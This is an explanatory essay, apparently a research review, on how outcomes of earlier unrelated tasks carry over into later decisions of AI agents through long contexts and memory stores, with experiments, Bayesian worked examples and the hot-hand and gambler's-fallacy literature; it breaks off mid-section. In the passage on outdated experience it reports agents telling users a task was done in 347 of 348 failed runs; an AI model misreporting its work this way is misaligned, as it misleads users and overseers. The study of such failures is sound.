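# How earlier, unrelated outcomes shift the later decisions of AI agents

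## How an agent's past enters a new task

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many agents work through one task after another, and what happened in an earlier task can change how they handle a later one. Any such effect is called carryover. Much of it is useful. For example, an agent that has already found out which server holds the backups should not have to find out again. Carryover is doubtful when the earlier task has no bearing on the later one, but its success or failure still seems to affect the agent's decisions.

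Suppose an agent spends the morning trying to repair a damaged customer database. Its repair script aborts twice, and the user writes that the database is still down. In the afternoon, the same agent reviews a grant proposal for a study of river sediment and gives it 5 out of 10. The text that the model receives still includes the record of the failed repair, so the failure may have lowered the score.

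The score alone doesn't show whether the failed repair affected the review, because the proposal may deserve a 5. To find out, we would need to know what score the same agent would have given the same proposal if the repair had worked and nothing else had been different. Nobody can observe that for a single review, but researchers can easily approximate it with a language model by running the review many times after a history that ends in failure, and many times after an otherwise identical history that ends in success, then comparing the average scores. They need many runs because a model's output can vary even when its input does not. If the averages differ by more than chance would produce, the outcome of the repair changed the review. Whether the agent mentions the repair matters much less, because it could apologise for the failure and still score the proposal fairly, or never mention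 it and score the proposal lower.

### What a model keeps between calls

A language model takes in text and produces text, normally without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this statelessness in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, and treat it as the reason agents need memory systems. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to the company's Claude models is also stateless by default, so an application sends the full conversation again with every request. A beta feature lets the server hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests, which changes only where the transcript is stored.

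According to the same page, developers may write the model's earlier turns themselves. This is very convenient for studying carryover, because a researcher can invent one version of the morning's repair that works and another that fails, and the text is the model's only information about the repair.

A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output, including instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and documents. An episode is one task from start to finish, including its outcome. The outcome is the recorded result, such as success, failure, gain, loss, acceptance or rejection, and it is usually a small part of the record. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists observations, goals, actions, tool calls, reasoning and feedback among the things an episode may contain. The record of the failed repair might run to several thousand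 words, with only the two words "still down" reporting the outcome.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in its context, without any change to its weights. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) studied how models learn from outcomes in this way. It offered them a series of contracts to solve programming problems, paying one dollar for a success and charging one dollar for a failure. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, its solution, the verdict and its running profit stayed in the context. Leading models differed considerably in how they learned from this record. They had good reason to take it into account, because it showed their own results on the same kind of problem. An unrelated outcome, such as a failed database repair before a task about river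 sediment, offers no such guidance, but it enters the new task by the same mechanism.

Some systems write experience into the weights, through continued training or small add-on modules, but they are the exception among deployed agents. Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of work from 2022 to early 2026, that developers find such memories hard to inspect and delete. When the weights are fixed, the failed repair can affect the review only through the context, which it can enter by two routes.

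### A long shared conversation

The simpler way for an agent's past to enter a new task is for the user to continue the same conversation. The user pastes the proposal below the morning's exchange, and the application sends the model everything: the repair request, both scripts, two error logs, the complaint and the proposal. It sends all of this again at each step, so if the review takes ten steps, the model receives the error logs ten times.

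Long conversations of this kind are common. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a white paper about the company's coding agent, recommends a "durable thread" for work that the user expects to revisit, where preferences, old decisions and open questions accumulate. It advises keeping one thread per stream of work, which would put the repair and the review in separate threads. But one of the threads it suggests is a "Chief of Staff" that handles messages, follow-ups and meetings, so that thread will mix unrelated matters.

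Batch evaluation is another everyday case. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had three language models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals, one after another in a single context, in each of 200 random orders. When a model reached the last proposal, its context held its 29 verdicts on the other proposals.

Every model has a limit on the length of its context, so some systems use compaction, in which a model replaces the older conversation with a summary. The record of a repair from that morning, for example, might shrink to one line, such as "two attempts failed". Du warns that repeated summarising loses rare details, a problem known in the survey as summarization drift. The outcome will probably survive longer than the error logs, since a good summary of a task includes how it ended.

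### A memory store, in four steps

Starting a new conversation clears the morning out of the context. It does not clear a memory store, which consists of records that an application keeps outside the model and places in its context in later episodes. Du describes the arrangement with two equations, lightly simplified here:

action = π(input, R(M, input), goals)

new M = U(M, input, action, feedback, reward)

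Here M is the store, π is the model's way of choosing an action, R reads from the store and U updates it. The failed repair enters through the second equation, as feedback or a low reward. It can influence a later action through the first equation whenever R selects a record of it. The equations form a loop because the agent's actions shape the store's contents, which shape later actions. Du notes that one bad write can therefore do damage for many steps.

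*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into five operations, one of which is evaluation and governance. Four steps are enough to follow a single record from one task to another: writing, consolidation, retrieval and insertion.

The simplest way to record a task is to save the whole transcript, but more often a model writes a shorter note. OpenAI's *Memories*, the documentation for this feature in Codex, describes software that waits until a conversation has been idle for a while and then turns the useful parts into files. The documentation lists "known pitfalls" among the things worth remembering, and these would presumably include a script that aborted twice.

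A past outcome can also reach a new task as advice in a note. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 256 invented recurring jobs, such as sending invoices. Each job had two interchangeable tools, one with a better record than the other. In a scripted earlier run, the agent picked the tool with the better record and was assigned either a success or a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then saw the tools' full record and chose a tool for the next run. After a failure, sessions given the lesson from it chose the tool with the worse record 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions given an irrelevant fact instead.

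This study varied the outcome, which few studies do, but the next run repeated the same job rather than moving to an unrelated one. Most of the effect also came from jobs whose log did not state that failures were independent, where one could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign of a fault. Six of the eleven models showed the effect clearly, while for the other five Nakayashiki could say only that it was smaller than ten percentage points.

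Consolidation rewrites stored records into summaries, lessons or rules. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature in which a model reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. This rewriting can remove what a record was about. Suppose the note on the database repair blames an incomplete backup that the agent had assumed was sound. Merged with notes on two or three other setbacks, it might become "verify claims before accepting them". That rule leaves out the database, so the agent could apply it to a grant review. Du calls this danger over-generalization, where an agent blindly applies a lesson from one context in another. Developers can steer the process. The sample instruction in Anthropic's documentation tells the model to ignore one-off debugging notes, which would probably have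 prevented this case.

Retrieval selects the records that will accompany the new task, commonly by similarity. An embedding model turns each record into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The software does the same with the new task and returns the nearest records. The morning's repair log should be far from the sediment study, but it may be the closest match in the store if the proposal's data-management plan has a paragraph on its database of core samples. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes the general problem, in which records that look alike but call for different decisions compete for retrieval.

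Past records can also enter a new task without being similar to it. A system that always returns the five nearest records will return five even when none is relevant. Other systems use criteria besides similarity. Generative Agents, an influential 2023 simulation of a small town, ranked memories by recency and self-rated importance as well as relevance, as Du recounts. An unrelated failure from an hour earlier would score well on two of the three if the agent had marked it as important.

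Insertion puts the selected text into the context. Some products insert memories without any search. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives an agent a directory of files that it can read and edit, and the interface adds an instruction to view that directory before doing anything else. An agent about to review the sediment proposal would begin by listing its files. From a file name like "failed_db_repair.md", it would learn that an earlier repair had failed, even before opening the file. A retrieved note and an old message are now both text in the context, so the two routes are the same from here on.

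### Common memory designs

Designs differ mainly in which records reach the context, and so in what becomes of the failed repair.

| Design | What the model receives in a new task | The failed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every earlier record, in order | Always present |
| Recent history only | The last few turns or records, while older ones drop out | Present that afternoon, gone after enough new work |
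| Similarity search | The records closest in meaning to the new task | Present if the wording overlaps or nothing closer exists |
| Summaries | A short account that a model rewrites from time to time | Perhaps a single line, most likely the outcome |
| Files the agent writes itself | Notes that the agent chose to save and later loads or opens | Present if the agent thought it worth a note |

Full history is the simplest of these, and researchers often use it as a baseline. *Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compares its own method with a "naive" system that appends every entry and reads all of them back. Recent history only, which Du calls a sliding window, is nearly as simple. Similarity search now appears in consumer products. Paying users of Anthropic's chat apps, for example, can ask Claude to search their past conversations. Claude Code, the company's coding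 agent, relies on files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session begins with a fresh context and then loads the first part of the notes the agent has written for itself. Those notes belong to one code repository, so a note about a repair in one project would not be loaded in another.

Du reports that hybrids of these designs are the norm in production, for example a short working context on top of a searchable archive. Developers build these systems because memory can help a great deal. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, replacing an active memory system with a long context alone cut completion from over 80% to roughly 45%, according to Du. Those tasks depend on one another, however, unlike the tasks in the grant review. Such a benchmark rewards an agent for using past information but hardly tests whether it can tell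 when to ignore it.

### Outcome, content and length

By the afternoon, the agent's context contains three things from the morning that could change the score. The first is the outcome, that the repair failed. The second is the rest of the content, including the talk of databases, the error messages, the user's irritation, and perhaps a piece of advice. The third is length, because several thousand extra words now come before the proposal, whatever they are about. If length alone lowered the score, an equally long successful repair would have lowered it just as much.

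The obvious experiment does not tell them apart. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends comparing an agent that keeps its accumulated state with a matched agent whose state the experimenter has reset:

ΔP = P(stateful) − P(reset)

Comparing a stateful agent with one that has been reset is a good way to measure whether memory helps. But a reset removes the earlier outcomes along with the rest of the context's content and its length, so any of these could explain a lower score in the stateful agent. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore adds other comparisons, including a condition with a long context of matched size.

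Comparing agents that happened to fail with agents that happened to succeed also can't show whether the earlier outcome changed later decisions. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in a text-based simulation of household chores. The model completed 40.1% of runs with no error text in their history and 6.7% of runs in which error text made up at least two fifths of the history. Hard chores cause both errors and failure, so the gap could arise even if the error text did no harm.

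The researchers inserted extra turns into unfinished runs, either failed actions with their error messages or neutral turns of the same length. Three failed turns lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on how far the run had got, while three neutral turns lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9. Neutral filler would therefore account for about two thirds of the drop. Across all the settings tested, failed turns lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral turns did. The effect is real but modest, and it arose within a single task. The failed turns also differed from the neutral ones in wording as well as result, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the failure from the effect of the wording.

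To separate the effect of an outcome from the effect of content, an experimenter needs histories that match in everything except the result, as Nakayashiki's scripted runs did. The separation holds only until a model writes a lesson, because a lesson drawn from a failure can give different advice from one drawn from a success, and that advice is content. An outcome may therefore become content when it is saved to a memory store. If the only record of the morning's failed database repair is the note "be wary of optimistic plans", the failure can still affect the sediment proposal, even though the note mentions neither a database nor a failure.

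## When an earlier outcome is evidence and when it is not

An agent that scores a grant proposal lower because it earlier failed to repair a database seems to be making a clear mistake. But an agent that ignored all its past failures would make other mistakes, such as accepting jobs it cannot do. Deciding which failures to ignore requires a definition of irrelevance that does not depend on whether two tasks look alike.

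### Irrelevance and the carryover effect

Call the new task x and the history of earlier episodes h. The history is irrelevant to the task if, for every decision d that the agent could make,

P(d is right | x, h) = P(d is right | x)

The vertical bar means "given", and "right" means correct by the task's standard, such as the score a fair panel would give. For example, a well-informed reader might think there is a 40% chance that the sediment proposal deserves a 7. If hearing about the database repair doesn't change that chance or the chance of any other score, the repair is irrelevant to the score.

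A task may involve several decisions, and a history can be relevant to one of them but not the rest. The failed repair is no reason to change the score, but it might be a reason to double-check any database query the agent runs during the review. Relevance also depends on what the agent already knows, which counts here as part of x. An error message from a dead server is relevant to an agent that thought the server was running, but not to one that had already read the outage notice.

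The carryover effect describes what the agent actually does. It is the change in the probability of a decision when only the history changes:

carryover effect = P(agent chooses d | x, h₁) − P(agent chooses d | x, h₂)

If the agent scores the proposal 6 or higher in 55% of runs after a failed repair and in 70% of runs after a successful one, the carryover effect of failing instead of succeeding is −15 percentage points. Carryover is inappropriate when the agent's behaviour changes without a change in the evidence.

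Irrelevant history does not always affect later decisions. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), people and models played a game of picking out abstract shapes. When the earlier rounds contained no useful cues, each group did about as well after a wrong choice as after a correct one. This check is rough because it compares rounds that happened to go well with rounds that happened to go badly.

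### What to compare a history with

The size of a carryover effect depends on the comparison history, h₂. If h₂ is empty, the effect combines the influence of the earlier history's outcome, content and length. A neutral history of similar length removes the effect of length. Only the same history with the opposite outcome isolates the effect of the outcome.

These comparisons can give very different results. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, made all of them with six small open models in a simulated office. Each test used a tool call that was bound to fail and measured how likely the model was to write the same call again. The record showed either no earlier attempt or the same call followed by an error message, a success message or a bare acknowledgement. The table gives the results for the largest model (1.7 billion parameters) in nats, a logarithmic unit. An increase of one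 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

| Comparison | What differs | Increase in the log-probability of repeating the call |
|---|---|---|
| Failure against no record | The call, the error message and the added length | 13.9 nats |
| Failure against a bare acknowledgement | The error message | 2.2 nats |
| Failure against success | Whether the message reports failure or success | 1.0 nat |

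Most of the increase in repetition came from having the call in the context, whatever message followed it, so the top row alone does not show that failure makes the model repeat itself. Across models and settings, Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call. The history was highly relevant here, since a call that has just failed is a poor choice, and larger models within a family showed a weaker effect. But the same confusion can arise with unrelated tasks, where an experimenter may credit an earlier episode's outcome with an effect caused by its wording.

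Neutral text can also change a model's decisions. In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning of models that could either answer a question or hand it to a tool. A neutral sentence changed the rate of handing over by a median of 0.9 percentage points, but for one model on one set of questions it cut the rate by 31.4 points. The researchers therefore compared sentences expressing confidence with sentences expressing doubt, rather than with neutral ones. The same precaution applies when studying the effect of earlier outcomes, although this study varied only wording.

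Comparing runs after a success with runs after a failure does not show which outcome moved the agent, so an experimenter who wants to know also needs runs with no history. If the agent scores the proposal 6 or higher in 70% of runs after a success and 55% after a failure, a no-history rate of 70% would mean that the failure lowered the scores, and a rate of 55% would mean that the success raised them.

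### How far a relevant record should move an agent

Suppose an agent has to estimate its chance of completing a coding job. A Beta distribution is a standard way to express an uncertain belief about a success rate. Beta(a, b) has the mean a / (a + b), and one can think of a and b as counts of successes and failures. The agent starts with Beta(8, 2), so its estimate is 0.80, as if it had already seen eight successes and two failures. It then sees four successes and five failures at similar jobs. Bayes' rule adds them to the counts:

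Beta(8 + 4, 2 + 5) = Beta(12, 7), with mean 12/19 ≈ 0.63

The agent should lower its estimate by 17 percentage points. If the success rate is fixed and the jobs are independent, only the totals matter, so five failures in a row should lower the estimate no more than five scattered ones would. People often get this wrong, as the next section describes. If the nine earlier jobs share nothing with the next one, the agent should keep its estimate at 0.80.

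The difference can determine whether the agent takes the job. Suppose a success earns $1 and a failure costs $2. The job is then worth taking if the chance of success is above two thirds. At 0.80, the expected profit is 0.80 − 2 × 0.20, or 40 cents. At 12/19, the expected loss is about 11 cents. The record is therefore a good reason to decline a job only if that job is similar to the earlier ones.

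### A relevant record: the coding contracts

The contract experiment mentioned earlier put models in much the same position. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered each model 512 sequences of nine contracts, one sequence for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable problems (2⁹ = 512). They drew these from 271 programming problems that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed. They swapped some of the problems for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Half of all contracts were therefore beyond the model, and a model that accepted every contract would break even on average.

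Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned well. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so greater general ability did not guarantee better learning. Even the models that learned remained overconfident. After eight contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above one half.

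Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it declined more contracts, not because it got better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The earlier verdicts could justify roughly that much improvement. Every order occurred exactly once, so a solvable contract was as likely after three failures as after three successes. The verdicts were therefore evidence about the overall success rate but not about when the next failure would come. If the researchers had told the model at the start that it would fail half the contracts, it would have learned little more from the verdicts, apart from clues about which kinds of problem were hard.

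This experiment shows that a relevant record can improve decisions, but it does not isolate the effect of outcomes, because it compares later contracts with earlier ones and the later context contained more code and text as well as more verdicts. The instructions also told the models to treat each accepted contract that they failed as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 received the same instruction and barely changed, so the instruction was not sufficient to produce caution, but it may explain part of Sonnet 3.5's. In a thread that mixes coding with grant reviews, a similar instruction could encourage a model to treat coding failures as evidence that it is overconfident about grants.

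*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tests newer models and comes closer to isolating the effect of marking past answers right or wrong. Kim and Moon asked 26 open models that accept images to predict their accuracy on 11 kinds of visual task. Without any record of past answers, the predictions were off by 22 percentage points on average. The error fell to 12 points when the prompt listed 15 of the model's past answers to questions of the same kind, marked right or wrong, but only to 19 when the same answers were unmarked. Most of the benefit therefore came with the marks, although the marked record also gave the correct answer to each question the model had got wrong. More accurate models predicted roughly the success rate in their record, while less accurate ones mostly predicted a higher rate.

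Kim and Moon did not give the record to the proprietary models in their study, but some of those models err in the opposite direction and underestimate their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted an accuracy 18 points below what it achieved, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's prediction was 12 points too low. An unrelated failure that made such a model more cautious would add to this error.

Outside feedback is useful because agents judge their own work poorly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents that had seen a proposed solution gave less well-calibrated estimates of success than agents that had not yet begun. But in a memory test with lists of 20 or 40 items, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that corrective feedback lowered the models' stated confidence whether or not the answer was correct. The same general drop might carry over to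 other kinds of task, but the experiment tested only one kind.

### A related record that has expired

Evidence can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose tools changed without notice. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. An agent first completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on the same version or the other. A third group had no earlier task. The services accepted outdated requests without an error, so an agent could schedule a meeting with no participants and receive the usual confirmation.

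In some tests the documentation was incomplete. For example, it gave the priority range as 1 to 4 but not which end was highest. Agents without experience succeeded in 63% of these tasks, mostly because their assumptions happened to be right. Agents with valid experience succeeded in all of them, but once a change had made that experience outdated, agents with it succeeded in only 23%, fewer than agents with no experience.

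Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, while beginners succeeded in 88% to 100%, depending on the kind of change. Many beginners searched the documentation before acting, but at most 6% of experienced agents did. Experienced agents also mentioned their earlier task about as often when it was outdated as when it was valid. Success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

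Success after a change ranged from 5% for MiniMax-M3 to 100% for Qwen3.8-Flash when the tool definitions listed the fields and the documentation was complete. Qwen3.8-Flash read back the stored result after every change it made. Instructing agents to do this raised average success from 46% to 91%, but took more than twice as many model calls as agents made with valid experience. A notice that the service had been updated raised average success only to 50%. Xu and colleagues also replaced the agents' own earlier task with one the researchers had written. When that task included a step that checked the result, agents copied the check and success rose to 88%, so an experiment with invented histories can hide the problem.

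None of this is carryover of an outcome, because every earlier task had succeeded. The researchers varied whether the content of the experience was still correct. Their results still help show when earlier experience counts as irrelevant. When the documentation was incomplete, the user had explained the priority scale in the earlier task and the agent had no sign of a change, so trusting that explanation was reasonable, even if checking would have been wiser. It is harder to defend an agent that wrote "attendees" while the current tool definition listed "guests", because the old call was then no longer evidence about the field's name. Yet when a change was visible in this way, 69% of experienced agents' first attempts still used the old form. Carryover can therefore be inappropriate even between two nearly identical tasks.

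### The argument that carryover between unrelated tasks is an error

The argument rests on the assumption that an agent should choose the decision most likely to be right on each task, given what it knows. An irrelevant history doesn't change how likely any decision is to be right, so the best decision stays the same. If a successful repair and a failed repair are both irrelevant to the proposal, the best score is the same after either one. An agent that gives different scores must therefore be giving something other than the best score in at least one case.

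This also applies to a model whose answers vary from run to run. If either the failure or the success makes the model give the best score less often, the model is right less often after that outcome.

The argument does not establish which history leads to the mistake, and a decision made without any history can also be wrong. Suppose an agent estimates its probability of succeeding at a job as 0.80, when the true probability is 0.60. If an unrelated failure lowers its estimate to 0.63, the agent will correctly decline the job that costs $2 on failure, but only by luck, since the same failure would lead a well-calibrated agent to refuse a good job.

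Ties are an exception. If a 6 and a 7 are equally defensible, the failed repair can affect which one the agent gives without making the score any less accurate. This may still be unfair, since two applicants with equally good proposals could receive different scores because of a failed database repair that had nothing to do with them.

The opening assumption also leaves out the stakes. An agent may sensibly prefer a safe answer to one that is slightly more likely to be right but disastrous if wrong. The argument still works if the agent should choose the answer with the best consequences on average, rather than the one most likely to be right. But then the history must leave unchanged both each answer's chance of being right and its consequences. Some histories that look unrelated do change the consequences.

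### Hard cases

Suppose the repair script aborted because the agent's command line was cutting off long programs, and the agent needs the same command line to unpack the data attached to the sediment proposal. Say the agent had put the chance of a faulty command line at 5%. If a faulty one would cause two aborts with probability 0.9, and a sound one with probability 0.1, Bayes' rule raises the chance of a fault to

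(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

That is good reason to test the command line before relying on it, but not to think less of the science. If the data will not open, the agent should report a fault on its own side rather than mark the applicant down.

Earlier items are relevant when an agent grades each item relative to a batch. If a foundation will fund the best five of 30 proposals, the right decision on each one depends on the quality of the other 29. Earlier acceptances also matter if each one uses up a place. But if the foundation funds every proposal that meets a fixed standard, the other 29 do not affect whether this one should be funded. They might help an agent understand a vague standard, which is a reason to reread them, but a run of rejections alone is not a reason to reject the next proposal.

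When an agent's computing budget is limited, earlier work can reduce what it can do later. If the morning's repair used up most of the day's allowance, the agent may have to check fewer of the proposal's calculations. A successful repair and a failed one that used the same amount of computing would leave the same allowance, so comparing them should still show no difference in the agent's later decisions. The exception is when the agent will have to retry the repair tonight and should save some of its allowance for it.

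A user's standards can also carry over between topics. If the user rejected the morning's repair report because it did not explain which files the agent had changed, the same user may well want reasons for each criticism in the grant review. The rejection is evidence about how to write the review, but not about the quality of the proposal. If the user had written only "rejected", the evidence would be much weaker, because the agent could not tell whether the user disliked the report's style or wanted a working database.

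In each of these cases, we can identify something the two episodes share and the decisions it affects. There is no obvious shared factor for the river sediment score and the original failed repair.

### When the agent cannot tell what is related

One might object that an agent cannot know in advance which tasks are unrelated. Two tasks can share a hidden cause, and an agent that dismissed every failure on a different topic would miss it. Some carryover may be unavoidable if an agent is to notice such causes.

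*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental support for this objection. The researchers had models play 50 rounds of a quiz about common misconceptions. The models stated their confidence in each answer and received a score that rewarded honest confidence. The researchers then placed the record of the game before questions from other tests, including school mathematics. Calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, averaged 0.311 across four models and three tests without the record. It fell to 0.279 with the record alone, to 0.166 with an instruction to reason step by step alone, and to 0.130 with both.

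The record itself contributed little, and the experiment varied only whether it was present, not the outcomes in it. Without a neutral record of the same length for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from those outcomes. But Fang and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A model that overstates its confidence about misconceptions may do the same in mathematics. If so, its wrong answers in a quiz are evidence about how confident it should be in its answer to a sum, but not about what the correct answer is.

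The objection is right that a difference in topic does not prove irrelevance. It does not follow that the agent should treat every failure as relevant. An agent that is unsure can give a possible link the weight it deserves. Return to the agent that starts at 0.80 and would move to 0.63 if the nine earlier jobs were similar to the next one. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance of such a link, its estimate should be

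0.10 × 0.63 + 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.78

If the agent held the same Beta(8, 2) belief about the earlier jobs whether or not there was a link, their results do not change the 10% chance of a link, and a drop of about two percentage points is justified. The full 17-point drop would be justified only if the link were certain.

Learning from whatever is in the context may serve a model well on average, because most of what is there is relevant. A defender of carryover could also argue that such calculations are too much to ask of a model. But the habit still produces errors in some cases, and how much they matter depends on how often an agent's work mixes unrelated tasks.

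Uncertainty is easier to control in an experiment, because the experimenter can decide by coin toss whether the invented repair succeeds. The outcome then has no connection with the merit of the proposal. But the agent does not know about the coin toss, and if both tasks use a command line, it might reasonably suspect that the command line is faulty. A fair test therefore also needs two tasks between which a sensible agent would see no plausible link.

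## The hot hand and the gambler's fallacy in people and language models

People also misread earlier outcomes, and psychologists have named two of these errors. Both involve independent outcomes, meaning that each one has the same chance whatever came before. The gambler's fallacy is expecting a streak of such outcomes to reverse, as when a roulette player bets on red because the last five spins came up black. The hot-hand fallacy is expecting the streak to continue, as when another player bets on black after the same five spins. Because the spins are independent, neither player has a reason to prefer either colour.

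An agent that has just failed to repair a database might wrongly expect to fail at its next task too, or it might make the opposite error and expect to succeed because it has just failed. Research on people can suggest predictions, but it covers three phenomena that are easy to confuse.

### Belief, behaviour and performance

Someone who thinks tails has a 60% chance after three heads from a fair coin has a false belief about a random sequence. The direct way to detect such a belief is to ask what someone expects next.

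Autocorrelation is correlation between successive items of a sequence. It is positive when like follows like and negative when the sequence alternates more than chance. Suppose applications reach a judge in random order, and she approves half of them overall but only 45% of those that follow an approval. Her decisions are negatively autocorrelated, but this pattern in her behaviour doesn't show what she believes. She may think that two strong applications in a row are unlikely, or she may be comparing each applicant with the last one or keeping to a private quota.

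When someone's performance really depends on their past performance, that is a fact about the performer. If a basketball player hits 50% of her shots overall but 60% after three hits in a row, she has a hot hand, and a fan who expects the streak to continue is right.

Each of these can occur without the others. A person can know that a coin is fair and still alternate too often when making up a list of flips. A player can be slightly streaky while her fans think she is very streaky. This matters for language models because some researchers have asked them for probabilities, some for random lists and some for bets, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

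### The hot hand in basketball

The psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky surveyed 100 basketball fans and found that 91 believed a player who has made several shots in a row is more likely to make the next one. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), they compared this belief with shooting records. Over a season of home games, players for the Philadelphia 76ers made on average 46% of their shots after three hits in a row and 56% after three misses, the reverse of what the fans expected.

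Game records are hard to interpret because a player on a streak may try harder shots and opponents may guard him more closely. Gilovich and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 26 college players. Most took 100 shots, with no defender, from a distance at which they hit about half. Their shooting percentage was about three points higher after three straight hits than after three straight misses, a difference that chance could easily produce. The conclusion that the hot hand was an illusion became one of the best-known findings in psychology.

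More than thirty years later, the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo reported a bias in the method in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018). In their example, someone flips a fair coin three times and works out what proportion of the flips immediately after a head are also heads. The eight possible sequences are equally likely.

| Result | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Proportion |
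|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | none |
| TTT | 0 | – | none |

TTH and TTT have no flip after a head, so they drop out. The average of the other six proportions is

(1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 5/12 ≈ 0.42

One would expect 1/2, since the coin is fair. Eight flips in the table follow a head, and exactly four of them are heads. The discrepancy comes from averaging the proportions across sequences. HHH has two heads that follow a head but counts only once, the same as HTT, which has one tail that follows a head. Sequences with many heads contain more flips that follow a head, so the average gives those flips too little weight.

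The 1985 test compared the hit rate after hits with the hit rate after misses, and the bias affected both rates. With three fair flips, only HTH, HTT, THH and THT contain both a flip after a head and a flip after a tail. In those four, the proportion of heads after a head minus the proportion after a tail averages −1/2, rather than the zero one might expect. The bias shrinks in longer sequences and grows with longer streaks. Over 100 shots, a 50% shooter with no hot hand should have a measured hit rate about eight percentage points lower after three straight hits than after three straight misses.

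A player who does equally well after hits and misses in such a test therefore shows some sign of a hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, the average difference in the college experiment rose from about 3 percentage points to about 13, too large to attribute to chance. This reversed the 1985 conclusion for that experiment. It did not show that fans judge the size of the effect correctly, and it gives roulette players no reason to bet based on past spins, since the spins of a fair wheel are independent.

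The same bias arises when an experimenter studies agents in short sessions, calculates the success rate after a success in each session, and then averages those rates. An agent whose earlier outcomes don't affect its later ones will appear to alternate between success and failure.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

It is hard to tell whether such errors affect people who make serious decisions for a living, because real cases rarely arrive in random order. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found three settings where the order was close to random or they could adjust for any pattern in it.

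Each immigration court in the United States assigns asylum cases to its judges at random, and each judge normally hears them in order of filing. Chen and colleagues analysed 150,357 decisions that 357 judges made between 1985 and 2013. On average, the judges granted asylum in 29% of cases.

They also used data from an experiment in India by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper. In each session, experienced loan officers reviewed six real applications in random order. Banks had already processed these applications, and the researchers knew which loans had turned out well, so they could identify mistakes. The officers knew that their choices would affect their own pay but no actual loans.

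The last setting was professional baseball. When a batter does not swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike if it crossed a defined zone and a ball if it missed. Pitches do not come in random order, but a tracking system had recorded where each one crossed the plate, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches in the same place. Their data covered about 1.5 million calls by 127 umpires from 2008 to 2012.

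In all three settings, a positive decision made the next positive decision less likely.

| Decision-makers | Cases compared | Change in the chance of a positive decision after a positive one |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | All | −0.5 points |
| Asylum judges | Same day and same type of case, leaving out judges who grant nearly all or nearly none | −3.3 points |
| Loan officers | Flat pay | −8 points |
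| Loan officers with moderate approval rates | Flat pay | −23 points |
| Umpires | All called pitches | −0.9 points |
| Umpires | Consecutive called pitches | −1.5 points |

The average effects are mostly small, but they can still change some decisions. Chen and colleagues estimate that the effect changed 1.6% of asylum decisions in the group where it averaged 3.3 points, and 9% of decisions by the moderate loan officers on flat pay.

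The effect was stronger after streaks: judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two denials, a gap equal to about a fifth of their usual grant rate. The effect was also about three times as large when two successive applicants had the same nationality. It was close to zero when one applicant had come forward voluntarily and the other had applied after being caught by the authorities, perhaps because judges see these as different kinds of case.

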